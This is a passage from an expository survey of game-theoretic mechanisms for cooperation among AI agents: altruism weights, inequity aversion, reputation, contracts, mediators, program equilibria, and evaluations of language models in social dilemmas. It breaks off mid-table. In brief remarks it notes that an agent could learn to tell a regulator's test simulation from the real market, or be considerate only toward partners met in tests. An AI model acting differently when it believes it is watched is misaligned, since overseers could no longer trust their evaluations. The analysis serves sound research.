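*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) starts from selfish agents who agree to share what they earn. Each keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is best for everyone regardless of what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator ends up with 3 points after sharing if it cooperates and 5s if it defects, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. At the self-interest level of 0.6, each player receives 0.6 of its own reward and 0.4 of the other's,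 so it weights the other's reward 2/3 as much as its own.

In a group of n players, keeping a share s of one's own reward is equivalent to an altruism weight of w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1) × s). In the ten-player public goods game, an agent can keep 30% of its reward. With a hundred players it can keep only 3%, though the equivalent altruism weight is still only 0.33. Willis and colleagues also show that players can keep more if they choose carefully whom to share with. In one of their games, three players stand in a ring, and each can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next player. Each can keep 60% of its reward if everyone shares equally with both others, or 75% if each shares only with the player whose choice affects its own payoff.

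The two measures agree on the prisoner's dilemma but can differ on other games, because Apt and Schäfer require only one good equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues rule out the bad ones. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does and to play safe otherwise. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. The self-interest level is 2/3 in the version that Willis and colleagues use, because players must share some of their payoffs before cooperation is the best response to a player who plays safe.

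Apt and Schäfer also found games with an infinite selfishness level, including competition between firms over quantities and a version of the tragedy of the commons. In these games, players choose from a continuous range. Near the group's best outcome, a player who takes slightly more gains a little and reduces the group's total payoff by far less, so the ratio of the player's gain to the group's loss has no upper limit. Only an agent with w = 1 would resist taking more. Partial altruism can still bring the group most of the way to its best outcome, but the selfishness level does not measure this because it is an all-or-nothing threshold.

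### Thresholds for agents that learn

In a matrix game, the threshold can be calculated directly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the threshold experimentally in three simulated environments, where agents move around a map and learn by trial and error. They first trained selfish agents, beginning with one and adding others. Then they made the agents share increasing amounts of their rewards, and looked for the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because the agents have to abandon strategies that already work for them.

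In Commons Harvest, seven agents gather apples that regrow only while some apples remain nearby. Selfish groups of up to four kept the apple patches alive, but groups of five or more depleted them. In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. The table shows the total reward for values of s near the threshold and the equivalent altruism weight.

| Share kept, s | Weight w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
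|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The evidence for a difference between the two games is weak, because they ran five training runs per setting and used a lenient significance cut-off of 0.1. With the more usual 0.05, both games would fall in the same range.

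Sharing rewards changed how the Clean Up agents divided the work. In one recorded group of selfish agents, three cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full time and gathered no apples, so all its reward came from its share of what the others gathered.

In both games the agents did best at the estimated threshold, ahead of a full team reward, which is equivalent to equal concern (w = 1). Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger personal stake helps an agent learn which of its actions mattered, and so avoids the lazy-agent problem. An agent with a high w values the group's success but does not necessarily learn how to bring it about. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward together gathered less than a single agent did alone.

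The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, and a green one gives 2 points split among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so eating green mushrooms earns more points in the long run, even for an agent that cares only about itself. Many trained agents still ate almost nothing but red ones, because the learning algorithm did not find the better strategy unless the number of agents grew gradually. The poor result came from this failure to learn and not from selfishness, although the agents' behaviour looked selfish. Sharing rewards did not help and slightly lowered the total, so a designer could not have fixed the problem by raising w.

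### Guilt and envy

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different kind of concern in 1999. In their model, people dislike unequal payoffs in either direction:

U_i = π_i − envy × (average lead of the others over i) − guilt × (average lead of i over the others)

Each average runs over all the other players and counts a negative lead as zero.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5 × guilt, while cooperating with one is worth 3. Once guilt reaches 0.4, defecting is no better than cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes stable. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at any level of guilt or envy, because an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 and may also envy the defector's 5. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they expect each other to do. With guilt of 0.6 and no envy, an agent cooperates if it thinks the other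 is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If envy is 1, the threshold rises to 86%.

The fragility is clearer in the public goods game. If the nine others all give, an agent needs a guilt weight of 0.7 to join them. If three of the nine keep their units, the agent has fewer people to feel guilty towards and needs a weight of 1.05, even without envy. An agent with that much guilt would rather throw away a point than stay a point ahead of everyone. The altruist's threshold is 0.26 however many others give. Agents motivated by guilt are exploited less badly than altruists, but a few free-riders can make them stop cooperating.

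Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put this utility into learning agents. They used groups of five in versions of the apple games in which agents could fine each other. Because rewards arrive at different times, each agent compared running totals in which older rewards faded. The strongest results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. This guilt weight is much smaller than the 0.4 above, but it applies at every step. If 95% of the running total carries over each step, the guilt from being one apple ahead eventually adds up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, the whole value of the apple.

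Guilt worked better than envy in the river-cleaning game, provided enough agents had it. In the harvesting game, envy worked better, even when only one agent in five was envious, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the fact that guilt and fines come right after the act, so the agents can learn from them, whereas the damage from overharvesting appears much later.

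In later work from 2020, McKee and colleagues trained populations with uniform and mixed degrees of concern for others. Willis and colleagues report that this work found some evidence of more equal payoffs in the mixed populations. They also criticise this whole approach because it relies on the agents' built-in dispositions, which a self-interested party may have no reason to adopt. Their reward-sharing scheme is meant to avoid that problem, and their 2025 experiments replaced hand-picked weights with an estimated threshold.

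### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

In the 2013 paper *Homo Moralis*, the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described an agent that partly evaluates an action by imagining that everybody takes it:

U_i = (1 − κ) × (payoff given what the others really do) + κ × (payoff if everyone acted like i)

The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality, in the sense of Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act as they could want everyone to act. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish.

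In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is worth (1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1 = 5 − 4κ, which falls to 3, the value of cooperating, at κ = 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates once κ exceeds 1/3. When κ is at least 1/2, the agent has no reason to defect, whatever the other player does. In the public goods game, the threshold for κ is 0.26, the same as for w, because each gift adds the same amount whatever the others give.

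| Form of concern | Mutual cooperation is stable from | Mutual defection is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight | w = 2/3 | only up to w = 1/4 |
| Inequity aversion | guilt = 0.4 | always |
| Homo moralis | κ = 1/2 | only up to κ = 1/3 |

The formula came from asking which preferences would survive evolution if agents that earned more left more copies of themselves. Suppose a few defectors appear in a population of cooperators. If pairs form at random, a rare defector almost always meets a cooperator and earns 5, while cooperators earn 3. But agents often meet their own kind, for example because relatives live near each other. Let σ be the chance that a rare newcomer meets another of its own kind. A defector then earns (1 − σ) × 5 + σ × 1 on average, which is the homo moralis formula with σ in place of κ. If σ is greater than 1/2, defectors earn less than 3 and die out.

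An agent with κ = σ therefore chooses the behaviour that would give a rare newcomer the highest payoff, so no newcomer can do better by behaving differently. Alger and Weibull proved under fairly general conditions that this degree of morality is evolutionarily stable when agents can't see each other's preferences, and that preferences leading to different behaviour are not. Pure selfishness is stable in their model when meetings are random. Copies of one AI model may meet each other far more often than they would by chance, which would favour a high κ. This holds only if developers keep and copy the agents that get the highest payoffs, and they may well select for something else.

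Homo moralis does badly when agents ought to do different things. Suppose one of two agents needs to file a report. Filing reduces the filer's payoff by 1, and each agent gains 2 if at least one report arrives. If both file, they get 1 each, and if neither does, they get 0. Two agents with κ = 1 that can't randomise therefore both file, for a total of 2. Two agents with w = 1 would accept one filing while the other rests, for a total of 3.

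### Laziness against altruism

The altruism weight can now go into the team model, in which n agents share their output equally and effort e_i costs c × e_i² / 2. An extra unit of effort brings the agent 1/n and its teammates (n − 1)/n between them. An agent that counts the teammates' gain at weight w chooses

e_i = (1 + w(n − 1)) / (n × c)

For a team of four, this gives the following efforts.

| | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
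|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| w = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When c = 1, the best effort is 1 and only fully altruistic agents reach it, so this is another game with an infinite selfishness level. Yet w = 0.5 raises the team's payoff from 44% to 86% of its maximum.

A selfish agent with c = 1 and a fully altruistic agent with c = 4 both work at 0.25 in the team, so a developer cannot distinguish them by their effort there. With no teammates, the formula reduces to 1/c, so the first agent works at 1 while the second still works at 0.25. To learn both an agent's c and how selfish it is, a developer has to test it alone and in a group.

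Altruism also offsets part of the restraint that an effort cost provides. If a designer quadruples the effort cost to make a team of four agents less active, and also sets w = 1 to make them considerate, the agents work exactly as much as they did before either change. The extra work from altruism benefits the team, but not necessarily anyone outside it.

The lower effort is a loss only if the higher cost is artificial. If effort really uses twice as much electricity, the true cost is c = 2, the best effort falls to 0.5, and fully altruistic agents choose it. If the designer has added a penalty and the true cost is still 1, the best effort is still 1, but fully altruistic agents choose 0.5, and the real payoff per agent falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Restoring full effort would require w = 7/3, so that each agent valued a teammate's payoff more than twice as highly as its own. The penalty is therefore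 justified only if the restraint it produces prevents a greater loss.

An artificial cost can also mislead altruistic agents. Suppose a job takes agent A 2 units of effort and agent B 1 unit, and the designer charges A 1 per unit and B 3 per unit. If A's altruism weight applies to B's artificial cost, A may take the job at a cost of 2 to spare B a cost of 3, even though B would have done it with half the effort. The designer can avoid this by applying the altruism weight only to task rewards and real costs.

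### Hamilton's rule for robots

Biologists have a similar formula for when an animal should help a relative. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a costly act if

r × B ≥ C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. The rule is an altruism weight with w = r. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a lioness that feeds her sister's starving cub. The cub's survival counts as 1 offspring, the food she takes from her own cub costs her 1/4, and r is at most 1/2. Since 1/2 is greater than 1/4, she should feed it.

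Robots have no genes, so Butler and Egerstedt define relatedness, r, as the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own. If the tasks have importance 1 and 4, the first robot has r = 4 and accepts a cost up to four times the benefit it provides. The second has r = 1/4. They simulated two robots that had to swap places and pushed each other away at close range. Selfish robots would get stuck face to face. When the robots followed the rule and their tasks were equally important, they got past each other. When one robot's task was less important, that robot backed up and took the longer way round.

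Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, applied the same ratio to robot teams exploring dangerous ground. Each robot's own payoff rises with new information and falls with duplicated work and risk to itself. To this it adds each teammate's payoff, weighted by the teammate's value relative to its own. The robots plan separately but pursue one objective, because multiplying robot i's utility by its value λ_i gives the same sum for every robot, namely everyone's payoffs weighted by their values.

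The best plan for the team is therefore an equilibrium, but an equilibrium is guaranteed to be the best plan only under strong conditions on the shape of that objective. Otherwise the robots can settle on a plan that several of them could improve by changing together, but that no single robot can improve alone. In simulations, the altruistic robots duplicated less work, kept further apart and shifted risk towards the less valuable robots, while covering about as much of the map. The approach suits a fleet with one owner who assigns the values. If the agents came from competing firms, each would gain by overstating its own importance.

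### Inferring the weight from behaviour

Nobody sets w explicitly in most trained agents, so a developer would have to infer it from the agents' behavior. An agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma might have a w above 2/3, or it might be selfish with a private dislike of defecting.

Villin and Dimitrakakis studied this problem for agents whose reward is their own private reward plus an altruism weight times the average of the others' private rewards. They proved that observing one group is generally not enough to recover the private rewards, even if the altruism weights are known. Observing each agent in at least two groups solves this if the groups' members behave differently enough. In the example, the altruist changes its behaviour when its partner gains nothing from cooperation, but the agent that merely dislikes defecting does not. Adding one agent can create enough variety,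 and in the best case three groups are enough.

They tested their method on randomly generated games and on a cooking simulation in which antisocial chefs have to work together, and report that it accurately recovered both the private rewards and the altruism weights. When they used estimates that mixed up the two to build a new agent that was meant to be altruistic, it could work against the others.

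The method assumes that an agent has the same concern for everyone and that the agents know each other's private rewards. The first assumption fails if an AI agent favours copies of itself or is considerate only towards partners it has met in tests. Moving the agent between groups of familiar partners would not reveal that it treats unfamiliar ones less considerately.

### Altruists among selfish agents

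When an agent with w = 0.7 plays the prisoner's dilemma against a selfish agent, the selfish agent defects. The altruist still cooperates, because cooperating is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to it and defecting is worth only 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. The altruist earns 0 and the selfish agent earns 5, but the altruist has no reason to switch to defecting, given how it weighs the payoffs.

In a population where a fraction x are altruists and pairs form at random, an altruist earns 3x on average and a selfish agent earns 1 + 4x. At x = 0.9, an altruist earns 2.7 and a selfish agent 4.6. Selfish agents earn more at every value of x, so if agents copy whichever type earns the most, altruists disappear, even though each agent earns 3 in a population of altruists and only 1 in a selfish population.

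*Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) found the same pattern in a simulation of 500 individuals who could decide for themselves or buy an AI system to decide for them. They played randomly generated games in pairs and tended to copy those who were doing better. The AI systems saw the payoffs accurately and could predict a human's move, whereas humans saw the payoffs with errors. A selfish AI maximised its owner's payoff, and a utilitarian one maximised the total for both players, which corresponds to w = 1.

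When everyone used the utilitarian AI, average wealth was 378, compared with 149 for a population without AI. But individuals never chose it, because it often sacrificed its owner's interests to benefit others. When all types competed, the selfish AI spread to 54% of the population. Its owners averaged 370, while those without AI averaged −104, because the selfish AI exploited them and left them too poor to buy it. When AI was free, the selfish type reached 89% and the average fell back to about 150.

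A compromise type of AI did better. It pursued its owner's gain but checked whether the humans it dealt with were worse off than they would have been against another human, and compensated them if they were. About 40% adopted it, and both adopters and non-adopters ended up richer than in a world without AI. However, it could not compete with the selfish type, so Fernandes and colleagues conclude that it would need regulation. The simulation assumes that AI can already identify everyone's interests correctly, so its numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic behind the altruists' disadvantage applies generally.

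### When both give way

Altruism can also cause trouble when all the agents are altruistic. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) describes two vehicles at a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. If both drive, they crash, and if both wait, they wait forever. A gets 1 if it goes first and 0.9 if it goes second, while B, which is faster, gets 1 and 0.8. Agents with w = 1 compare the total payoffs, which are 1.9 if B goes first and 1.8 if A does, so both agree that A should wait.

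Suppose the vehicles are identical. The totals are then equal whichever goes first, so concern for the other doesn't determine which should go. If w exceeds 1, each prefers the other to go first. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, since either would do better by driving if it knew the other would wait. But two copies of the same program that choose simultaneously and without randomness will make the same choice, and can keep making it.

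Kampik and colleagues rule out the standstill by explicitly making it unacceptable for both agents to wait, and they use a fixed order to choose between equally good plans. Without that coordination, their simplest agents each pursued their own best acceptable outcome and crashed. The example illustrates the danger of a deadlock but is not evidence that altruism causes one in practice. In Butler and Egerstedt's simulation, altruism resolved a deadlock. Identical agents need a way to break ties, such as a random delay or a serial number.

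### Caring about each other's utility

It might seem kinder for an agent to value another's utility, including the other's own concern for people, than to value its bare payoff. This creates a loop. For two agents with the same weight,

U_1 = π_1 + w × U_2 and U_2 = π_2 + w × U_1

If both have a payoff of 3 and w = 0.5, each has a utility of 6. With w = 0.9, each has a utility of 30. With w = 1, the equations have no solution, because each utility would have to exceed the other by 3. For two agents with w below 1, the loop increases the utilities but doesn't change the agents' choices.

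In larger groups it changes the choices too. With n agents, solving the equations shows that each behaves as if its weight on another's payoff were

w / (1 − (n − 2) × w)

In a group of ten, a weight of 0.1 on the others' utilities acts like a weight of 0.5 on their payoffs. The utilities grow without limit as the weight w approaches 1/9, and beyond that the solution no longer represents what the designer intended. If a designer mistakenly applied the public goods threshold of 0.26 to the agents' utilities, the formula would give 0.26 / (1 − 2.08), or about −0.24, and agents built on that solution would be spiteful. If the program instead updated each utility repeatedly from the others' latest values, the numbers would grow until the program failed. Designers can avoid both problems by applying the weight to the others' own payoffs, as Butler and colleagues do for their robots.

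### When considerate drivers cause a jam

In a congestion game, each player chooses a route, and every road gets slower as more players use it. Caragiannis and colleagues found in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (2010) that altruism can make the worst equilibrium of such a game worse. When delays rise in proportion to traffic, the total delay in equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total if players are selfish, but it can be 3 times the lowest possible total if they value everyone's delay equally.

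For example, suppose three drivers can each take a short route or a long one. Each driver's short route uses their own main road and side road. The long route uses the other two drivers' main roads and the next driver's side road. A main road takes 3 minutes for each car on it and a side road takes 2. If everyone takes the short route, each road carries one car and each trip takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. If everyone takes the long route, each main road carries two cars and each trip takes 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 minutes.

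Suppose all three drivers are on their long routes, which take 14 minutes each. A driver who switches to the short route joins two cars on the main road and one on the side road, so the trip takes 9 + 4 = 13 minutes. The switch saves that driver 1 minute but adds 2 minutes in total to the other two trips. A selfish driver switches, the others then gain by switching too, and all three trips end up taking 5 minutes. A driver with w above 0.5 stays on the long route to spare the others, so if all three have such a w, their trips still take 14 minutes.

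Each altruist is right about the effect of switching alone, but doesn't consider that the others would follow. Everyone taking the short route is also an equilibrium for altruists, so altruism doesn't force them to stay on the long one. Apt and Schäfer cite a bound by Chen and colleagues for games of this type. It guarantees that the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most twice the lowest possible total at w = 0, and the guarantee improves with altruism until the best equilibrium achieves the lowest total at w = 1. Altruism therefore helps agents that can agree on a joint plan, but altruistic agents that adjust one at a time may get stuck. A homo moralis would leave the long route immediately, because it would also consider how long the trip would take if everyone switched.

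## Cooperation between selfish agents: repetition, reputation and contracts

An agent that cares about nobody else may still cooperate if the rules of the game make cooperation benefit it. Suppose two agents with an altruism weight of zero play the prisoner's dilemma and expect to meet again. An agent that defects gets 5 points in the current round instead of 3, but it may lose its partner's cooperation in every later round.

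### Repeated games

Let δ be the chance, after each round, that the same two agents play another. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and defecting in every round after that. Two such agents get 3 a round for as long as the game lasts, which is 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. An agent that defects gets 5 once and then 1 a round. Cooperating is at least as good when

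3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9, but at δ = 0.3 they are worth 4.3 and 5.4. In the public goods game with ten players, a lone free-rider gets 3.7 instead of 3, then 1 a round once everyone else stops giving. The threshold for δ is therefore 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26.

Both thresholds equal those for κ, the degree of morality of a homo moralis, because multiplying the first inequality by 1 − δ gives the homo moralis calculation with δ in place of κ. The prospect of punishment makes a selfish agent act as if it were considering what would happen if everyone defected, but only while the game is likely to continue. If both agents know which round is the last, they will defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

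According to a family of results called the folk theorem, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1 and each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so any achievable pair of average payoffs that are both above 1 is possible in equilibrium.

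That includes some bad outcomes. Suppose A cooperates in every round, B defects in every second round, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. A averages 1.5 per round and B averages 4. If δ is at least 0.85, A does best to keep cooperating, because it would otherwise get 1 per round. Permanent defection by both is also an equilibrium for any δ.

Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each agent may aim for an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination of strategies may be neither stable nor good. They also cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in repeated games.

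### Retaliation and mistakes

An agent using grim trigger never cooperates again after the other player defects. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, two such agents have only a 37% chance of getting through 50 rounds without setting off permanent defection. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is milder. It became famous for its success in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. An agent that defects once against tit for tat can restore mutual cooperation by cooperating in the next round and accepting a payoff of 0. It gains 2 from defecting and then loses 3 with probability δ, so tit for tat deters this only if δ is at least 2/3.

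Mistakes still do lasting damage. If A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A cooperates, then A defects while B cooperates. They keep alternating, each averaging 2.5 points a round, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In a long enough game, they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of moves and average only 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

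B could end the feud by overlooking A's defection. If δ is above 2/3, B would earn more by forgiving than by retaliating, so the threat to retaliate is not fully credible. But partners could exploit an agent that always forgave. If the agent forgives a defection with probability g, a partner that defects once gains 2 and then loses 3 × (1 − g) on average. To deter defection, g can therefore be at most 1/3, even when the game is almost certain to continue.

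### Reputation among strangers

Many agents meet a given partner only once, but later partners can punish a defector if they hear about it. Suppose each defection becomes public with probability q, and everyone then defects against the culprit for good. Let δ now be the chance that the agent plays another round with anyone. A defection gains 2, and if it becomes public it costs 2 in each later round, so deterrence requires

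q × 2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, or q ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

At δ = 0.8, at least a quarter of defections must come to light.

An agent that can change its name escapes this punishment. If a new identity costs 1, an agent that defects in every round and buys a new name each time earns 5 − 1 = 4 a round, more than the 3 it would earn honestly. The price must be at least 2 to remove this gain. Alternatively, the others could distrust all newcomers, but this would also penalise the honest ones.

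The record also needs to show why an agent defected. If punishing a cheat looks the same as cheating, agents that punish lose their own good reputation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that avoids this by giving an agent a bad reputation only if it defects against partners in good standing. The paper also points out that an agent that cooperates with everybody is free-riding in its own way, since it leaves the burden of punishment to others.

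Reputation can abruptly stop sustaining cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions change gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from all the players to none.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Martin Nowak, 2006) includes direct and indirect reciprocity among its five mechanisms. If helping costs c and gives the recipient a benefit b, direct reciprocity requires the chance of meeting again to exceed c/b. Indirect reciprocity requires the chance of knowing someone's reputation to exceed the same ratio. Kin selection follows Hamilton's rule. In network reciprocity, cooperators survive by clustering together, and in group selection, groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. The list concerns evolution and does not include contracts, mediators or readable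 code.

### Contracts and mediators

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both agents agree that whoever defects gives the other 2.5 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, even if the two never meet again. With a payment of t, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − t, so t must be at least 2 to make mutual cooperation stable. When both agents cooperate, neither pays. If t is between 1 and 2, one agent defects and pays while the other cooperates.

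The contract takes effect only if both agents accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Even with a good contract on offer, there is an equilibrium in which both agents reject it and defect.

A mediator chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it, without changing the payoffs. Suppose it publishes a plan to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. Two agents that delegate get 3 each, and if one withdraws, it gets at most 1. Delegating is never worse than defecting, because the mediator defects for an agent whose partner doesn't delegate. A mediator could also help the three altruistic drivers stuck on their long routes by moving them all to the short ones at once.

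### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents might be able to inspect each other before they act. In a program game, each owner submits a program that reads the other owner's program and then picks a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner gains by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, each gets 3, and an owner who switches to any other program gets at most 1. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this equilibrium is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

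*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build more flexible programs, which can cooperate with programs that are written differently and never cooperate with one that defects. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a simpler program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Two such programs run each other in turn until one cooperates outright, and every program in the chain then copies that move. This takes 100 runs on average, or four if the 1% is raised to 25%. A program that always defects would earn an average of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 against the 25% version, which is still less than the 3 each program gets from mutual cooperation.

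The game also needs a rule for programs that never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating them as if they had defected. As with the other arrangements, mutual defection is still an equilibrium (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | What agents must be able to see or enforce | Easier for AI agents than for people? |
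|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The partner's identity and past moves, with no known last round | Partly. Logs are exact, but an owner can replace an agent |
| Reputation | A shared record that a new name cannot wipe clean | Partly. Records are cheap to share, but new names are cheap too |
| Contract | Who did what, and a transfer of something both sides value | Often, if software can check the moves and make the payments |
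| Mediator | Its plan, who has delegated, and its control over their moves | Yes. An agent can hand over an account or a tool |
| Readable code | The code that will actually run | Yes for short programs, but not yet for neural networks |

Reading each other's code is the arrangement most specific to software, but it suits today's agents poorly. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read the way CliqueBot reads a few lines of code. Two agents could verify that they run the same model, but they might still have different instructions.

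In that case each agent would face a near-copy of itself. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, an agent could reason that its partner will probably make the same choice, and therefore cooperate, since each gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. It could also reason that its choice does not cause its partner's, and therefore defect. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right, and only preliminary work exists on training agents to follow the first.

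Agents can also be copied into simulations. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, a market regulator runs copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange, where harmful strategies are easier to detect, and fines the agents real money if their copies use them. An agent that cannot tell the simulation from the real market has a reason to avoid harmful strategies in both. A regulator could not do this with human traders. The method stops working if the agent learns to recognise the simulation.

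### CoopEval: four kinds of rule, six models

Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediation and contracts can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, and that repetition and reputation can too if the game is likely enough to continue. They then tested whether language models would cooperate under these rules.

They used four games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5. The traveller's dilemma works like Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality example, with prices from $2 to $5 instead of quality levels. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

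Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

With repetition and reputation, each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. One version of the reputation rule showed a partner's past games, and the other also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the group voted, and everyone played under the winning proposal.

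In the table, 0 stands for the payoff when everyone defects and 1 for the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, longer chain of histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
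| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average and were the only rule that worked well in the three-player public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game but achieved only a third of the possible gain in the public goods game, where a player cannot punish one free-rider without also hurting the other contributor.

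Reputation was poor at encouraging cooperation, and extra information made it less effective. Several models free-rode or undercut their partners in the first round, before anyone had a reputation. Surprisingly, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Cooperation under reputation also rose when the chance of another round fell, although the theory predicts the opposite. The models evidently weren't following the equilibrium strategies that make reputation work.

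The groups did better at designing rules. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Because the groups voted on proposals, one good proposal was also enough for everybody. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which largely explains why mediation came second.

A contract can also transfer points from one agent to another. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would get if everyone defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would get if everyone cooperated. These figures varied widely between repeats, but Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes overly nice under contracts.

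Next, they simulated a population whose users gradually switched to the models that earned more. With no cooperation rule, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition, and to about 1 with mediation and with contracts. Models that failed to cooperate, or exploited others, lost users as their victims became rarer. By contrast, competition removes altruists from a population of selfish agents. However, the simulation only changed the mix of six existing models and did not include agents trained specifically to exploit the rules.

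The models' written reasoning referred mostly to their own payoffs and to equilibrium play, which supports the view that cooperation here did not need altruism. But the tests assumed ideal conditions. The software enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, mediators always followed their published plans, and no agent could hide a move or return under a new name. The score of 0.80 for contracts therefore measures what these models can do when enforcement is already guaranteed.

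### The Memory Curse: when agents remember too much

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that longer memory often hurts, even though an agent can always ignore old rounds. Seven open models played versions of the same four games for up to 500 rounds, each against copies of itself. The agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. They knew there was a 99% chance of another round, far above the level needed to make cooperation stable.

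Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives the cooperation rate for some of the 28, including two where cooperation did not decline.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
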